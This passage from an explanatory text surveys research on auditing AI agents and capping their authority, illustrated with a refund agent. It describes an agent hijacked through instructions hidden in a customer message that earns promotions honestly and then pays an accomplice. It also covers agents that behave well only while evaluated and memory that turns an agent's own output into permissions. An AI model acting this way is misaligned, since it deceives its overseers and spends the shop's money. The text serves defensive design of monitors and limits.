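Audits also let a learner learn from a source that an attacker controls completely. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies a bandit problem in which the attacker sees each choice and its true reward, and can replace every reward with any value from 0 to 1. The learner can use resources to verify the reward of the option it has chosen, and the attacker can't alter a verified reward.

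Without verification, about log T false reports over T rounds are enough to mislead any algorithm with logarithmic regret, much as Liu and Shroff found. The attacker can do this by reporting 0 whenever the learner chooses an option other than the attacker's target. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no attacker can mislead UCB with substantially fewer false reports, because by any late round t, UCB has tried every option at least log(t/2) times, whatever rewards it has received.

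Their simplest defence, Secure-ETC, first explores the options and verifies every reward. It stops exploring when the chance of having picked the wrong option is at most 1/T. From then on, it uses the winning option and ignores all reports, so false ones can do no harm.

Exploration takes about log T / Δ² verified rewards for each inferior option, where T is the number of decisions and Δ is the gap between that option's average reward and the best option's. The regret is about log T / Δ. With the shop's gap of 0.04, and ignoring constants, the shop has to verify about 5,800 of 10,000 decisions (58%), or about 8,600 of a million (less than 1%).

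No algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret with substantially fewer than order log T verified rewards. Suppose the attacker reports 0 in every unverified round. The reports then contain no information about which option is better, so the learner must rely on its verified rewards. Its chance of choosing wrongly can't shrink faster than exponentially in the number of those rewards. Logarithmic regret requires that chance to fall to about 1/T, so the learner needs a number of verified rewards proportional to log T.

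These guarantees assume that each option's average reward never changes. If the agent's supplier replaced its model after the exploration phase, Secure-ETC would not detect the change and would keep using the agent. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, builds verification into UCB and needs a number of checks of the same order, but its guarantee depends on the same assumption.

#### When verification has a fixed limit

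If the learner can verify at most B rewards and the attacker has no limit, regret on some problems is at least of the order of

T × √(K/B),

where K is the number of options. This seems to contradict the logarithmic result. The difference is that Secure-ETC can verify more rewards when the gap is small, while a learner with a fixed budget can't. With two options and 200 verifications, a gap of around √(2/200), or 0.1, may go undetected, and the shop could lose that much on every decision. Rangi and colleagues also show that if each verification costs as much as one unit of regret, the total cost on some problems is at least of the order of T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million decisions.

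The outlook is better if the attacker also has a limit, the corruption budget C. Their third algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, verifies the first B/K uses of each option. It then keeps each later estimate within a small margin of that option's verified average. Its regret is at most about

min(C, T/√B),

leaving out logarithms, constants and factors that depend on K.

Over a million decisions, the careless clerk's C is 60,000, while T/√B with 10,000 verifications is 10,000. The agent's verified average, based on 5,000 checks, would be close to 0.90. Even if the clerk's reports put the agent's success rate at 0.951, the algorithm would cap its estimate at about 0.92 once the estimated gap had settled near 0.04. That is below the specialist's 0.94, so it would favour the specialist.

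This guarantee covers only attackers who must place their false reports before seeing the learner's choice. For attackers who can wait until they see it, Rangi and colleagues describe a similar result if the learner knows C in advance. They leave open the case where C is unknown.

Several learners can share the work of verification. Shi (2026) shows in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* that a team needs a total of about K/Δ² verified rewards, multiplied by a logarithm. This holds even if the adversary knows which rewards the team verifies and corrupts a fixed share of the rest. The learners recommend options to one another and give a range for each option's value, calculated only from verified rewards. Shops in a chain could use one another's audits in this way without trusting anyone's unaudited records.

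### Epistemic Source Alignment

The shop can also use audits to decide which validators to believe. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) proposes a method for agents that learn from the feedback of several evaluators, most of whom may be biased. "Objective decoupling" is the paper's term for a lasting gap between what such an agent learns to pursue and what its designers want.

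The first proof shows that learning well from a biased signal guarantees a steady loss on the true one. Suppose the shop's learner compares the agent with the specialist, and the careless clerk's verdicts make the agent look better, at 0.951 against the specialist's 0.94.

1. A good learning algorithm's regret, measured by the *recorded* rewards, is at most about √(T ln T).
2. Each request that goes to the specialist adds 0.011 to that recorded regret. The learner can therefore choose the specialist at most √(T ln T)/0.011 times.
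3. All other requests go to the agent, and each costs the shop 0.04 in true reward.

The limit in step 2 grows more slowly than T. If we leave out constants, at least 66% of requests go to the agent across a million decisions, and at least 96% across 100 million. The true loss approaches 0.04 per decision, twice what a learner would lose by ignoring the feedback and choosing at random.

#### How the weights change

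Their remedy, Epistemic Source Alignment, gives each evaluator a weight, with all weights equal at the start. The agent learns from the weighted average of the evaluators' feedback. After the evaluators have responded to an action, the system decides at random, for example with a probability of 10%, whether to run a check. If it does, it compares each evaluator's feedback with the result and updates the weight:

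w ← w × exp(−η × loss).

The loss is the difference between the feedback and the check, and η controls how fast trust changes. The system then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose the shop has four careless clerks who approve everything and one careful clerk who is always right, and that the check is a full audit. When an audited refund was correct, all five clerks have a loss of 0 and their weights don't change. When it was wrong, the four careless clerks have a loss of 1. With η = 0.5, this multiplies their weights by 0.61 relative to the careful clerk's. After ten audits of wrong refunds, their combined share has fallen from 80% to about 3%. But only one decision in ten is wrong, so the shop will need about 100 audits to find ten wrong refunds, or 1,000 decisions if it audits a tenth of them.

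In the main experiments, 80% of the evaluators were biased. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal worth 20 points while avoiding lava, which carried a 50-point penalty. The biased evaluators gave 10 points for a worthless "candy" square and reported a penalty of only 1 point for lava. Agents that learned from the average or median of the feedback went for the candy. The only check, which was for lava, revealed a 49-point error in the biased feedback. This was enough to eliminate those evaluators' influence, and the agent learned to reach the goal.

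In another experiment, most evaluators penalised a simulated one-legged robot for moving. Ordinary learning taught the robot to stand still, while the new method restored its forward motion. Ghasemi and Crowley's text describes the check signal as a simple test of whether the robot was making progress, but their settings list it as the true reward. If the settings are right, the method received the true reward on about 10% of steps, which is much more information than a basic safety rule would provide.

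The third experiment was a bandit problem with ten options and ten evaluators. Dawid and Skene's method, which infers reliability from agreement, worked with 20% biased evaluators but failed at 60%. Epistemic Source Alignment still worked at 80% but failed at 100%, when no evaluator was left to trust. Ghasemi and Crowley describe this as a safe failure in which every weight goes to zero, but their published algorithm always rescales the weights to add up to 1, so they can't all go to zero.

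#### Do honest evaluators do better on the checks?

The proof that biased evaluators lose their influence assumes that every truthful evaluator has a lower average loss on the checks than every biased one, by some fixed margin. Ghasemi and Crowley call this assumption Informational Dominance.

The check works in the grid experiment because the biased evaluators also lie about lava, where it applies. If they told the truth about lava and lied only about candy, all evaluators would have the same loss, and the biased ones would keep 80% of the weight. The weighted feedback for candy would be about 8 points, and the agent would pursue candy as before.

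Where no check applies, the method assumes that an evaluator is as reliable as on the checked cases. This could mislead a shop that relied on easy checks. Software can easily verify that a refund is within the $100 limit, but not that the customer returned the goods. The method would therefore keep giving full weight to a clerk who respects the limit but never asks about the goods, and reduce the weight of one who investigates returns carefully but sometimes overlooks the limit.

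Random audits of the true outcome come closer to meeting the assumption, because a clerk's average loss is then their actual error rate. But one weight per clerk hides differences between types of work. A clerk who is reliable on small refunds but careless with large ones could still have the highest weight when a large request comes in.

Ghasemi and Crowley also consider evaluators who adapt to the checks. If a check has a typical error of σ, an evaluator can keep its influence only if its average bias is at most 2σ. They conclude that such an evaluator is no longer effectively adversarial, but whether that is true depends on how small a bias can do harm. If σ is 0.05, an evaluator with a bias of 0.1 can keep its influence, and that bias is more than twice the gap between the shop's agent and its specialist.

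### Certified selective automation

With enough audited cases, a team might let a judging model decide the clear cases and send only the rest to a person. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, study how much human review a judge can replace this way. The judge scores each run (one attempt by an agent at a task) from 0 to 1. Without human review, runs below a lower threshold count as failures and runs above a higher one count as successes.

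For each threshold, the researchers' certificate guarantees with 95% confidence that at most a share α of the automatic verdicts are wrong. This guarantee applies to the average over those verdicts, so any particular verdict may be much less reliable. To find the threshold, they test 40 candidates on runs with known outcomes. For each candidate, they repeatedly sample tasks at random with replacement and calculate the error rate. They accept a candidate if the error rate stays within α in nearly all the samples, then choose the accepted candidate that covers the most runs.

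With α at 10%, the certificates allowed judges to reject these shares of all runs automatically:

| Judge | Web tasks | Tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the purpose | 58.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 0% |

On separate tasks, about 3% of the small judge's automatic rejections were wrong for web tasks and 1% for tool use, both well within the limit. If a person needs six minutes to review a run, reviewing a thousand runs takes 100 hours. The small judge would save about 59 of those hours for web tasks and 30 for tool use.

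But these certificates cover only rejections. With α at 10%, Gan and colleagues couldn't certify automatic successes on any of their seven sets of tasks, and at 20% they could only for tool use. The judge can therefore take over the review of obvious failures, but a system that promotes agents mainly needs reliable confirmations of success.

The error limit is also hard to interpret without the underlying success rate. The refund agent is wrong 10% of the time, so a validator that confirmed everything would have the same error rate. A useful limit for the shop would have to be much lower than 10%.

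#### Several runs of the same task

Some tasks are harder than others, so agents tend to succeed or fail together on a task. Repeated runs of one task therefore provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks, just as judges with correlated errors provide less evidence than independent judges. One set of web tasks had 512 runs, 16 for each of 32 tasks, and the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.80. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, the 16 runs of a task are equivalent to about 1.2 independent runs, and all 512 are equivalent to about 39.

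The usual certificate treats all 512 runs as independent. With α at 20%, the judge could reject 98% of them under this certificate. But only 16% of the runs were successes, so rejecting every run would also have kept the error rate below 20%. When Gan and colleagues redrew the set of tasks at random, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the draws, although the certificate's stated limit was 5%.

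Their own method is almost certain to pass this test because it chooses its threshold with the same kind of redrawing. Better evidence comes from the results on separate tasks and from simulations in which its certificate failed in at most 1% of trials, with as few as 20 tasks. The method is an approximation with no proof for small samples, but methods that have such a proof certified nothing on any of the seven sets. The usual certificate was also valid in all the simulations, so the evidence against it comes from a single set of real tasks.

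Refunds can be correlated too. If 100 audited refunds involve only five faulty products, the shop has learned much less than the number suggests.

#### Training on certified verdicts

Gan and colleagues also used the judge's certified rejections of new runs as failure labels and retrained the judge on them. In each of six rounds, between 0% and 4.1% of these labels were wrong, below the 10% limit. For tool use, the share of runs the judge could reject under a certificate rose from 29.3% to 34.3%, then to 34.7%.

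On web tasks, the judge's score rose from 57.5% to 58.5% after one round but fell to 46.5% after the second, even though only 2.4% of the second round's labels were wrong. The certificate limits how many labels are wrong, but not how unusual the selected runs are. All of these labels marked runs as failures, and they came from runs the judge already found easy to reject. The researchers attribute the decline to training on this skewed selection twice. They could not have reliably detected it from the 175 labelled runs they had set aside for choosing thresholds, because on those runs the judge appeared to get worse in the first round and better in the second.

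Each round also produces a new judge, which needs a new certificate. The judge also needs a new certificate if the *agent* learns from its verdicts, because the agent's mistakes may change.

### Late and mistaken audits

The theorems on limited verification assume that a verified reward arrives at once and is correct. Real audits can take weeks, so their results are out of date when they arrive. The results available so far are also biased if audits that uncover a problem take longer, for example because the customer disputes the finding. Suppose the shop starts 50 audits and 44 are complete after two weeks, with one error. Reporting 1 in 44 could be misleading, because the other six audits could bring the total to anywhere from 1 to 7 errors in 50, or 2% to 14%. The shop can report that range, or wait for the whole batch before deciding on a promotion.

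Audits can also be wrong. If an auditor faults 1% of correct decisions, the estimate changes little for an agent that is right 90% of the time, but the apparent error rate roughly doubles for one that is right 99% of the time.

An auditor who misses the same mistakes as the clerk does more harm. Take again the case in which half of the agent's mistakes leave no trace in the file. The agent makes 100 wrong decisions per thousand, and the clerk confirms the 50 that leave no trace and 10 of the others. An auditor who rereads the file carefully will catch those 10 but also miss the 50. These audits would put f at 10/50, or 0.20, instead of 0.60, and the agent's competence at 0.95, the shop's promotion threshold, instead of 0.90. More audits of this kind would make both estimates more precise but no more accurate. To find the missing 50 mistakes, the auditor has to look outside the file.

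## Limits on autonomy that no record can raise

Audits can correct a competence estimate only if someone runs them and the auditor doesn't miss the same errors as the clerk. Until then, the estimate may be too high. Zhang and Zhang therefore propose an "effect ceiling", a fixed limit on what an agent can do, regardless of any evidence about its performance.

### Why an earned level guarantees so little

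Suppose the refund agent can earn its way up four levels. It starts by drafting decisions, then pays refunds of up to $20, then up to $100, and finally refunds of any size. Each promotion takes 96 recorded successes in 100. The agent is now at the $20 level, so it might seem that the shop can lose at most $20 on any decision. Zhang and Zhang's argument against this runs as follows:

1. The promotion rule relies on evidence from the agent's own work, such as test results or task outcomes.
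2. The agent can influence this evidence with the permissions it already has.
3. An attacker who controls the agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in a customer's message, can choose any available behaviour that satisfies the rule.
4. If such behaviour is available at every level, the agent can climb from each level to the next.
5. The shop can therefore count only on the limit at the highest level the agent can reach this way. In this example, the highest level has no limit.

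Even accurate evidence can mislead. A hijacked agent could judge easy refunds correctly until its last promotion, and then pay $5,000 to an accomplice.

This argument concerns the worst case. An ordinary 90% agent with accurate feedback still has only a 2% chance of passing a review. Zhang and Zhang accept that earned levels can reduce a system's typical exposure, but they object to treating the current level as a security limit. The fourth premise also needs checking for each system, since an agent that isn't allowed to run tests can't produce a record of passing them.

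*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) measured how an agent's own output can turn into apparent permission. The experimenters copied an agent's action log back into its history over three rounds. The model that maintained the agent's memory then created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in a control with neutral text. The rate of unauthorized actions rose by less than 3 percentage points, while the rate of legitimate actions ended 14.3 points below the control.

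### The ceiling and the clamp

When the shop authorizes the agent, it fixes a set B of all the effects the agent may have under that authorization. Only part of B, written P, is active at any time. A monitor outside the agent's control checks each action against P. When the system proposes a new set of permissions, the monitor applies what Zhang and Zhang call a clamp:

P = P_proposed ∩ B.

The symbol ∩ means the monitor keeps only what both sets contain. Suppose B covers reading orders, writing to customers and paying refunds of up to $100. After a spotless year, the system proposes that the agent may read orders, pay refunds of up to $500 and change customers' bank details. After the clamp, the agent may only read orders and pay refunds of up to $100. Only a new authorization from the shop can replace B.

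Below the ceiling, the system can remove permissions at any time without evidence, but to add one it needs whatever evidence the shop specified in the authorization. Replacing one permission with another, such as permission to issue refunds with permission to issue gift vouchers, also requires evidence because it lets the agent do something it couldn't do before.

These rules don't force P to shrink. Once a record has justified a permission, the system can keep proposing it, so P tends to drift up towards B. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar drift, in which promotions admitted separately add up to much wider authority. Zhang and Zhang recommend withdrawing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. Unlike a forgetting factor, this removes the permission itself. It lowers the typical exposure but not the worst case, because the agent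 can earn the permission back as it did before.

### Changes that suspend the authorization

The shop approved a particular agent, but the supplier may later replace the agent's model. Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which an authorization may stay in force. After any other kind of change, the monitor suspends the authorization before the next protected action (one with an effect the monitor guards, such as a payment), even if that action is within the ceiling.

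They suggest watching for changes to the agent's model, instructions or memory, to its tools, to any subagents it uses, and to the safeguards. They also suggest watching for changes in the status of outside content, such as when the agent stores a customer's email as a standing instruction, and in the phase of the task. An agent that moves from drafting refunds to paying them may be exactly the same program, but its next action has different consequences.

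A short list of permitted changes will interrupt work over harmless updates. A long one may permit several changes that are harmless separately but together give the agent a new route to an outside network. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main open problem in their model. The monitor also can react only to changes it detects, and a provider may replace a model without telling anyone.

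### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and Zhang's non-amplification theorem establishes that no change in the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings the user has issued. The short version of the proof is a chain, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B.

The theorem assumes that:

- every protected effect has to pass through the monitor;
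- the monitor's account of what an action will do covers everything it actually does;
- a subagent never gets more authority than the agent that created it;
- the agent can't alter the monitor or its records.

None of these assumptions is about the evidence for promotion, so the guarantee holds even if every verdict in the record is false. The second assumption is hard to meet in practice. Zhang and Zhang prove that if the monitor's information about the agent's tools is out of date, there may be no limit on the number of effects outside the ceiling.

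The theorem treats each effect separately, so an agent allowed to read customer records and send messages could still leak private data by combining the two. The theorem also doesn't show that an action is what the user wanted. Zhang and Zhang report no measurements and offer no general method for choosing the ceiling B. They note that a high ceiling weakens the guarantee and a low one interrupts useful work.

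### Evidence the agent can't produce

A limit below the ceiling is guaranteed only if every route to higher authority depends on a condition that the agent can't bring about with its current permissions and that doesn't come about independently during the session. Zhang and Zhang's examples include a person's countersignature, an outside attestation and an evaluator under independent control. If refunds above $20 need the manager's signature, $20 is a real limit until the manager signs. Gated exploration includes such a condition because the supervisor must approve each new level.

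Such a condition can be formally sound and still add little. If a manager signs whenever the score reaches 0.95, the record still determines the decision. An independent audit prevents the agent from inventing results, but an agent controlled by an attacker can pass by working honestly until the audit is over. If audits run automatically, the lower limit may last only until the next audit. Zhang and Zhang leave open how independent these conditions would be in practice.

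### What a cap on refunds can do

If an agent that is right 90% of the time is wrongly promoted and handles 100 requests a day, it can make about 440 wrong decisions before failures that surface late lead to its demotion on day 44. Capping each payment at $100 limits the total of any wrong payments among those decisions to $44,000, which a single uncapped payment could exceed.

The cap works the same way whether the shop's estimate is 0.90 or 0.99. It also helps justify the assumption, used in regret bounds for learning rules, that no single loss exceeds a known maximum.

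The $100 limit on refunds doesn't make the agent more accurate. The agent still gets 10% of its decisions wrong, and some of those errors deny refunds to customers who were entitled to them. The limit also means staff have to handle every larger refund, however good the agent becomes.

A $100 cap on each refund doesn't limit the total either. A hijacked agent could still pay out $10,000 a day, and it could split a $500 claim into five payments. *Artificial Id* (2026) recommends also limiting an agent's authority by type of action, time and financial budget, and making that authority revocable without relying on the agent. With a daily budget of $2,000, a hijacked agent that went unnoticed for 44 days could pay out at most $88,000, compared with $440,000 under the $100 cap alone.

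### Governed individuation

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also separates what an agent learns from what it may do. The operator writes the agent's mandate, its forbidden actions and its authority ceiling. The system calculates a digest of this text, a short code that changes if the text does, and recalculates it each time the agent starts. The agent's memory, skills and model weights aren't part of the text, so the agent can keep learning without changing the digest.

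A gate judges each action by its effect, whatever the agent calls it. The agent can tighten its own limits, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and produces a new digest. Qin and colleagues prove that over n actions

P(any effect exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_verifier(n) + δ_implementation + δ_digest.

The first term is the chance that the prediction program understates an effect. The others cover flaws in the gate's implementation and the chance that somebody substitutes a different text with the same digest. The bound doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, even if it has drawn a completely wrong lesson about what is allowed. It assumes that the agent's learning can't alter the ceiling, the gate or the store of signatures.

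The first term grows with use. If the verifier had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of understating each action's effects, the chance of at least one such error in a year at 100 actions a day would be about 31%. Qin and colleagues note that a sound verifier for every kind of action is impossible in general, and they don't claim to have one.

A second theorem covers new skills that the agent builds from old ones. The gate may allow the agent to read a secret and to send data over a network, but it must block a program that sends the secret. The verifier therefore has to detect effects that arise only when skills are combined. Zhang and Zhang's theorem about separate effects doesn't cover such information flows.

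Governed individuation has no equivalent of a transition envelope that suspends the agent after an update. If the refund agent's supplier replaces the model, the digest stays the same. The shop can verify that the $100 cap still applies, but it can't tell from the digest whether the new model is as competent as the old one. In experiments with two small language models that repaired code, the gate stopped every forbidden edit. But on each model's hardest set of tasks, none of the 12 attempts produced a genuine fix, with or without the gate.

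### Assurance-conditioned authorization

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, focuses on the evidence that justifies authority below a fixed ceiling. The system separately checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to present conditions. A test of last month's agent may be authentic and current but no longer apply after the agent is updated. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed.

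Shajari tested this with a simulated trading agent whose owner had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order. The evidence and the owner's policy initially justified live orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered a state that earlier evaluations hadn't covered, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and withdrew live trading. It restored the agent's authority when normal conditions returned. A refund shop could similarly reduce its agent's authority when the shop starts selling a new type of product, without waiting for failures.

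The design also numbers each version of the agent's authority. When that authority changes, orders approved under the old number are no longer valid. In the prototype, a local gateway rejected such an order before it reached the simulated broker. Without a check like this, payments approved before a refund agent was demoted could still go out from a queue.

Shajari recommends basing promotions on evidence from independently governed sources, such as protected logs, hidden tests and human review. "Independently governed" means the agent can't certify its own evidence or authorize its own promotion. The sources may still belong to the same organisation, so a careless clerk would qualify as one. Shajari acknowledges that separate sources can share data and infrastructure and fail in the same ways.

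The experiments covered reducing an agent's authority and restoring it, but not gradually promoting an agent from a low starting level. They also don't show that the system can withstand forged, suppressed or delayed evidence. If nobody reports a change, the agent keeps its old authority.

### Promoting slowly and demoting quickly

Below the limit on autonomy, the shop still needs a rule for promoting the agent, and it can choose one that is less sensitive to late or false verdicts.

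#### Promote on a lower confidence bound

Instead of requiring a posterior mean of 0.95, the shop could require a 95% probability that the agent's true success rate is at least 0.95. Starting from the flat line, this takes 99 successes in 100 rather than 96. The chances of passing a single review change as follows:

| Agent and feedback | Mean of at least 0.95 | Lower bound of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
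| 90% agent, perfect feedback | 2% | 0.03% |
| 90% agent, clerk who confirms 60% of mistakes | 45% | 4% |
| 90% agent, late failures, review on day 10 | 98% | 51% |
| 97% agent, perfect feedback | 82% | 19% |

In the last row, a 97% agent would need around 600 outcomes, instead of 100, to have roughly an 80% chance of passing. At ten requests a day, that is two months of supervision instead of ten days.

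The bound allows for luck but assumes that the verdicts are true. If the clerk marked 90% of mistakes as correct, the 90% agent would have a 43% chance of passing at 100 outcomes and would almost certainly pass at 1,000.

#### Keep a promotion provisional

The shop could also wait to confirm a promotion until most failures among the decisions behind it have had time to surface. Shajari suggests minimum observation periods and limits on value that rise in stages. For example, the agent might pay up to ten refunds a day, each of up to $20, without review for 90 days. The shop would then recount the outcomes of the 100 decisions that earned the promotion.

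The recount, like a 90-day waiting window, cuts the 90% agent's chance of passing from 98% to about 3% when failures surface late. During the 90 days, the agent makes about 90 wrong decisions, which can cost at most $1,800 in wrong payments. If it made 100 decisions a day, each worth up to $100, it would make 900 wrong decisions, which could cost up to $90,000.

A good agent also has to wait the full 90 days. If the shop receives 100 requests a day, staff will deal with 8,100 requests in that time that the agent could have handled alone. At two minutes each, that takes 270 hours. The recount still misses failures that surface after 90 days or never surface. Shajari also warns that an agent may behave differently if it can tell an evaluation from normal operation, so it might work carefully only until the promotion is final.

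#### Demote faster than promoting

Shajari suggests that demotion may reasonably be faster than promotion, with cool-down periods to stop the agent from switching back and forth. Zhang and Zhang's rules allow this too, since removing permissions never requires evidence.

Suppose a clerk checks a random sample of the promoted agent's decisions, and the shop demotes the agent if the clerk rejects at least 4 in a batch of 20. If the verdicts are accurate and the agent's success rate falls from 97% to 90%, the shop will demote it after about 150 sampled decisions on average. A plain average that started with 970 successes in 1,000 decisions would take about 400 more decisions to fall below 0.95. But if failures take weeks to surface, the rule can't respond to them until the clerk learns of them.

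Fast demotion also makes false rejections more damaging. With accurate verdicts, an agent that is right 97% of the time has a 0.3% chance of demotion in each batch. If the clerk starts rejecting 10% of correct decisions, the chance rises to 24%, and the shop will demote the agent after an average of about 80 sampled decisions. With the same clerk judging its work, the agent would then have only about a 0.3% chance of passing the ordinary review for promotion, so false rejections could hold back a good agent indefinitely.

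The shop can return the agent to advance approval at once, then audit the four or more rejected decisions before making the demotion final. With this clerk, the audit would find that about three in four rejected decisions were correct. The shop could then restore the agent's level and look into the clerk's verdicts instead.
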